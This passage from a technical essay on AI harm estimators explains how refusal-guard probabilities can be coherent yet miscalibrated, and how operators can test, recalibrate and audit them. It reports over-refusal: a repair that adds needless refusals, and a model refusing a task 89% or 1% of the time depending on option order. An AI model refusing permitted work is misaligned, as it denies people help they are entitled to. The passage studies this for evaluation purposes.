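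Comparing answers from a single model removes differences in ability between models. In all seven models that Potash tested, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. In the earlier example, the direct harm estimate was 0.05 and the sum calculated from the asker's intent was 0.011, a gap of 1.56 in log-odds. Whatever the true probability, at least one of the two estimates must be off by 0.78 or more, so its odds are wrong by a factor of at least 2.2.

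Close agreement between the two answers does not limit the error in this way. When they were within 0.1 of each other in log-odds, the direct answers still differed from the true values by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. An error of 0.41 can turn a true probability of 0.10 into an estimate of 0.14, which is above a refusal threshold of 0.12.

### Estimators that are coherent and wrong

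Suppose a request has a true injury probability of 0.20, made up of 0.12 for the first route (H1) and 0.08 for the second (H2). Three faulty estimators give these answers:

| Fault | H | H1 | H2 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every request | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Every injury probability halved | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Near-certainty | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.999 |

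Each set is coherent, but with a refusal threshold of 0.12, all three estimators would let the system answer a request it should refuse.

Training against betting losses can produce an estimator that gives every request the same probability of injury. If that probability is 5% and 5% of all requests lead to injury, the estimator is calibrated, so a calibration check won't detect the failure. An operator can detect it by comparing the estimator's Brier score with that of a forecast that always equals the base rate b. That forecast scores b(1 − b), or 0.0475 for a rate of 5%, and a useful estimator should score lower. The operator can also test the estimator without outcome data by writing pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact, such as whether someone will mix two chemicals outdoors or in a closed room, and checking that the estimate is higher for the more dangerous request.

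The second fault is a bias shared by all the linked questions. The rules can't expose it because they only compare the model's answers with each other. The operator has to compare the average estimate with the recorded frequency of harm, separately for each kind of harm. If 2,000 requests have an average estimate of 0.05, about 100 should lead to injury. If 200 do, chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 40 requests, the same rates would give two expected injuries and four recorded ones, and chance could explain the difference.

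An overall calibration figure can hide such a bias. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models and guards on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Of the five models in the main ranking, OLMo 2 had the lowest calibration error, at 12.7 percentage points, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts. Its calibration error was 31 points on harmful texts and 6 on harmless ones. Training guards toward the mean of their scores on paraphrases can also push them toward "safe", so it helps to report calibration error separately for harmful and harmless texts.

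Near-certainty satisfies many rules automatically. Dragonevskiy measured it with a score for how far a probability p is from an even guess:

informativeness = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0 or 1. Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, including questions about invented entities. Their low betting profits were therefore at least partly due to overconfidence.

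A high confidence score can be appropriate, since a justified harm estimate of 0.001 scores 0.99. A useful test checks whether confidence drops when the model lacks relevant information. SmolLM3, a model from another family, scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on real content than on invented content, as it should. A harm test could include invented chemicals with no stated properties and check that the estimates move toward the harm rate for chemicals in general.

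The operator should also count confident mistakes. Lek and colleagues report the share of texts that a guard misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. That cut-off doesn't suit rare harms. Among requests with a well-calibrated harm estimate of 0.05, one in 20 will lead to injury, and this measure would count each of those as a mistake made with 95% confidence. It is better to count injuries among the requests with the lowest estimates. If 10,000 requests have estimates near 0.001, about ten should lead to injury, and 50 would be clear evidence of overconfidence.

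Near-certain scores also make a threshold much less useful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

### Holding out kinds of question

The test should include kinds of question that were not used in training or repair. New questions of the same kinds are not enough, because a method can make the estimates obey one probability rule while they still violate others.

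*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) provides a pattern for such a test. Freedman and Toni assembled 517 claims, each with a negation, a narrower version and a broader version, and checked them by hand. In one experiment, Gemma 2 generated and scored arguments for and against each claim instead of stating a probability directly. With this method, the probabilities of a claim and its negation missed a sum of 1 by more than 10 percentage points in 72% of cases, down from 83%. But the share of narrower claims that correctly got a lower probability than the original claim also fell, from 62% to 55%. The claims have no known truth values, so this test can't measure accuracy.

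A developer could train a harm estimator on negations and paraphrases, then test it on partitions and on unstated facts such as the asker's intent. The developer should also reserve some kinds of harm and some wording templates for testing.

Projection satisfies every rule on its list by construction, so a test has to use questions those rules don't cover. Suppose a repair lowers H from 0.13 to 0.10, and the model separately gives "serious injury within a month" a probability of 0.11. The repaired estimate is now inconsistent with that answer, because an injury within a month is also an injury within a year, so H must be at least 0.11.

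### Calibration near the refusal threshold

For a refusal threshold of 0.12, the operator should report calibration in narrow bands, such as below 0.01, 0.01 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.12, and 0.12 to 0.20. To measure an injury rate of about 0.10 in one band to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, the operator needs about 860 requests from that band. In the lowest band, 3,000 requests with no injuries would show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.001.

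The share of harmful cases in the test set also matters. Hu used equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts so that a guard couldn't do well by flagging everything. But a score calibrated on such a set will be far too high in ordinary use. If only 1% of real cases are harmful, and the cases are otherwise similar, we have to divide the odds by 99. A score of 0.12 on the balanced set then corresponds to a probability of about 0.0014.

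Recalibration can undo a repair. Hu reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 with temperature scaling. Dividing all the log-odds by 2 in this way would change a coherent set of answers as follows:

| | H | H1 | H2 | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before scaling | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| After scaling | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

H and N still sum to 1, but the routes now sum to 0.37 instead of 0.25. An operator should therefore recalibrate, then repair, then measure calibration again.

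### Counting the decisions

The operator should count missed harms and needless refusals before and after the repair. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests would lead to injury if answered:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless requests refused, of 9,900 | 297 | 495 |

The repair prevents 10 injuries and adds 198 needless refusals. Hu's formula can be used to compare the two:

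cost = (1 − π) × (share of harmless cases refused) + π × λ × (share of harmful cases missed)

π is the share of cases that are harmful, and λ is the number of needless refusals that are as bad as one missed harm. The repair lowers the weighted sum of these two errors only if λ is above 19.8.

The refusal threshold already implies a value for λ. Refusing a request with harm probability p is worthwhile when λp > 1 − p, so a threshold of 0.12 implies λ = 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. At that value, the repair in this example makes the decisions worse. An operator who finds this unacceptable because the harm is a serious injury should lower the threshold.

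A repair can change individual decisions without changing the overall refusal rate. If it turns 60 answers into refusals and 60 refusals into answers, the rate stays the same but 120 people get a different response. Small details of a prompt can also have a large effect on refusals. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused one task on 89% of calls when the prompt listed a gamble first, and on 1% when it listed the safe option first. The safety filter gave no reasons, so the researchers couldn't investigate the cause. For each changed decision, the software should therefore record the prompt's wording, the raw answers, the rules it applied, the repaired numbers, and the decisions before and after the repair.

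Decisions changed by the repair are hard to judge because refused requests have no recorded outcome. The operator can use past requests that an earlier system answered, but that system may have filtered out many of the dangerous ones. For requests without outcomes, reviewers can assess the original and changed decisions without knowing which came from the repaired estimates.

No published study appears to have counted refusal decisions before and after enforcing coherence on harm estimates. The closest is a test in which Kang and Li counted how often their rule-based guard caught disguised attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. The test contained only unsafe prompts, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

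### Sending contradictory cases to a person

A system can also use a contradiction as a reason to pass the request to a person. Dragonevskiy suggests that a model should abstain when an audit finds a Dutch book against its answers. A narrower rule for refusals would save work by having the system defer only when the conflicting estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.12, it would defer on estimates of 0.10 and 0.15, but not on 0.011 and 0.05, because both of those lead to an answer.

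Potash's results give a rough idea of the review workload. The direct answer and the sum differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds for 2 of 130 cases (1.5%) with GPT-6.1 Sol and 32 of 130 (about 25%) with Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's average error was 0.89 on those 32 cases and 0.34 on the cases where it was nearly coherent. A service that receives 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them for a three-minute review needs 25 hours of reviewer time a day.

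Low confidence is a simpler signal, because it needs only one answer. When Na set aside the half of cases on which a single-pass guard was least confident, the guard's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. In Hu's tests, the same step cut Gemma 2's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo 2 still got 24.7% of the remaining cases wrong. An operator should compare low confidence with contradictions on the same requests, deferring the same number of cases with each. If contradictions don't reveal errors that low confidence misses, the extra questions aren't worth asking.

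Neither signal detects an estimator that is confident and coherent but wrong. Projection also removes the contradictions, so the software has to check the raw answers for them before projecting.

### The cost of each decision

Asking four linked questions in five wordings takes 20 calls per decision. A trained estimator needs one call, because the developer has already paid for the extra computation during training. At the average prices in Potash's study, the difference is:

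| Model | One call | 20 calls | Extra cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.0003 | $0.007 | $6,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.0025 | $0.05 | $47,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.011 | $0.22 | $210,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | $0.044 | $0.89 | $842,000 |

The first three rows use half-price batch rates, so the same calls would cost twice as much in a live service. If an estimator cost as much per call as GPT does live, $10,000 of training would pay for itself after about 106,000 decisions.

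A single answer can't reveal a contradiction, so a trained estimator still needs occasional checks. Running all 20 calls on 1% of requests would raise the average from 1 call per decision to 1.19.

The delay depends more on the type of model than on the number of calls. Na's single-pass guard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the guard that writes out its reasoning took about 10 seconds. Twenty sequential calls to a harm estimator as fast as the single-pass guard would take about 1.4 seconds.
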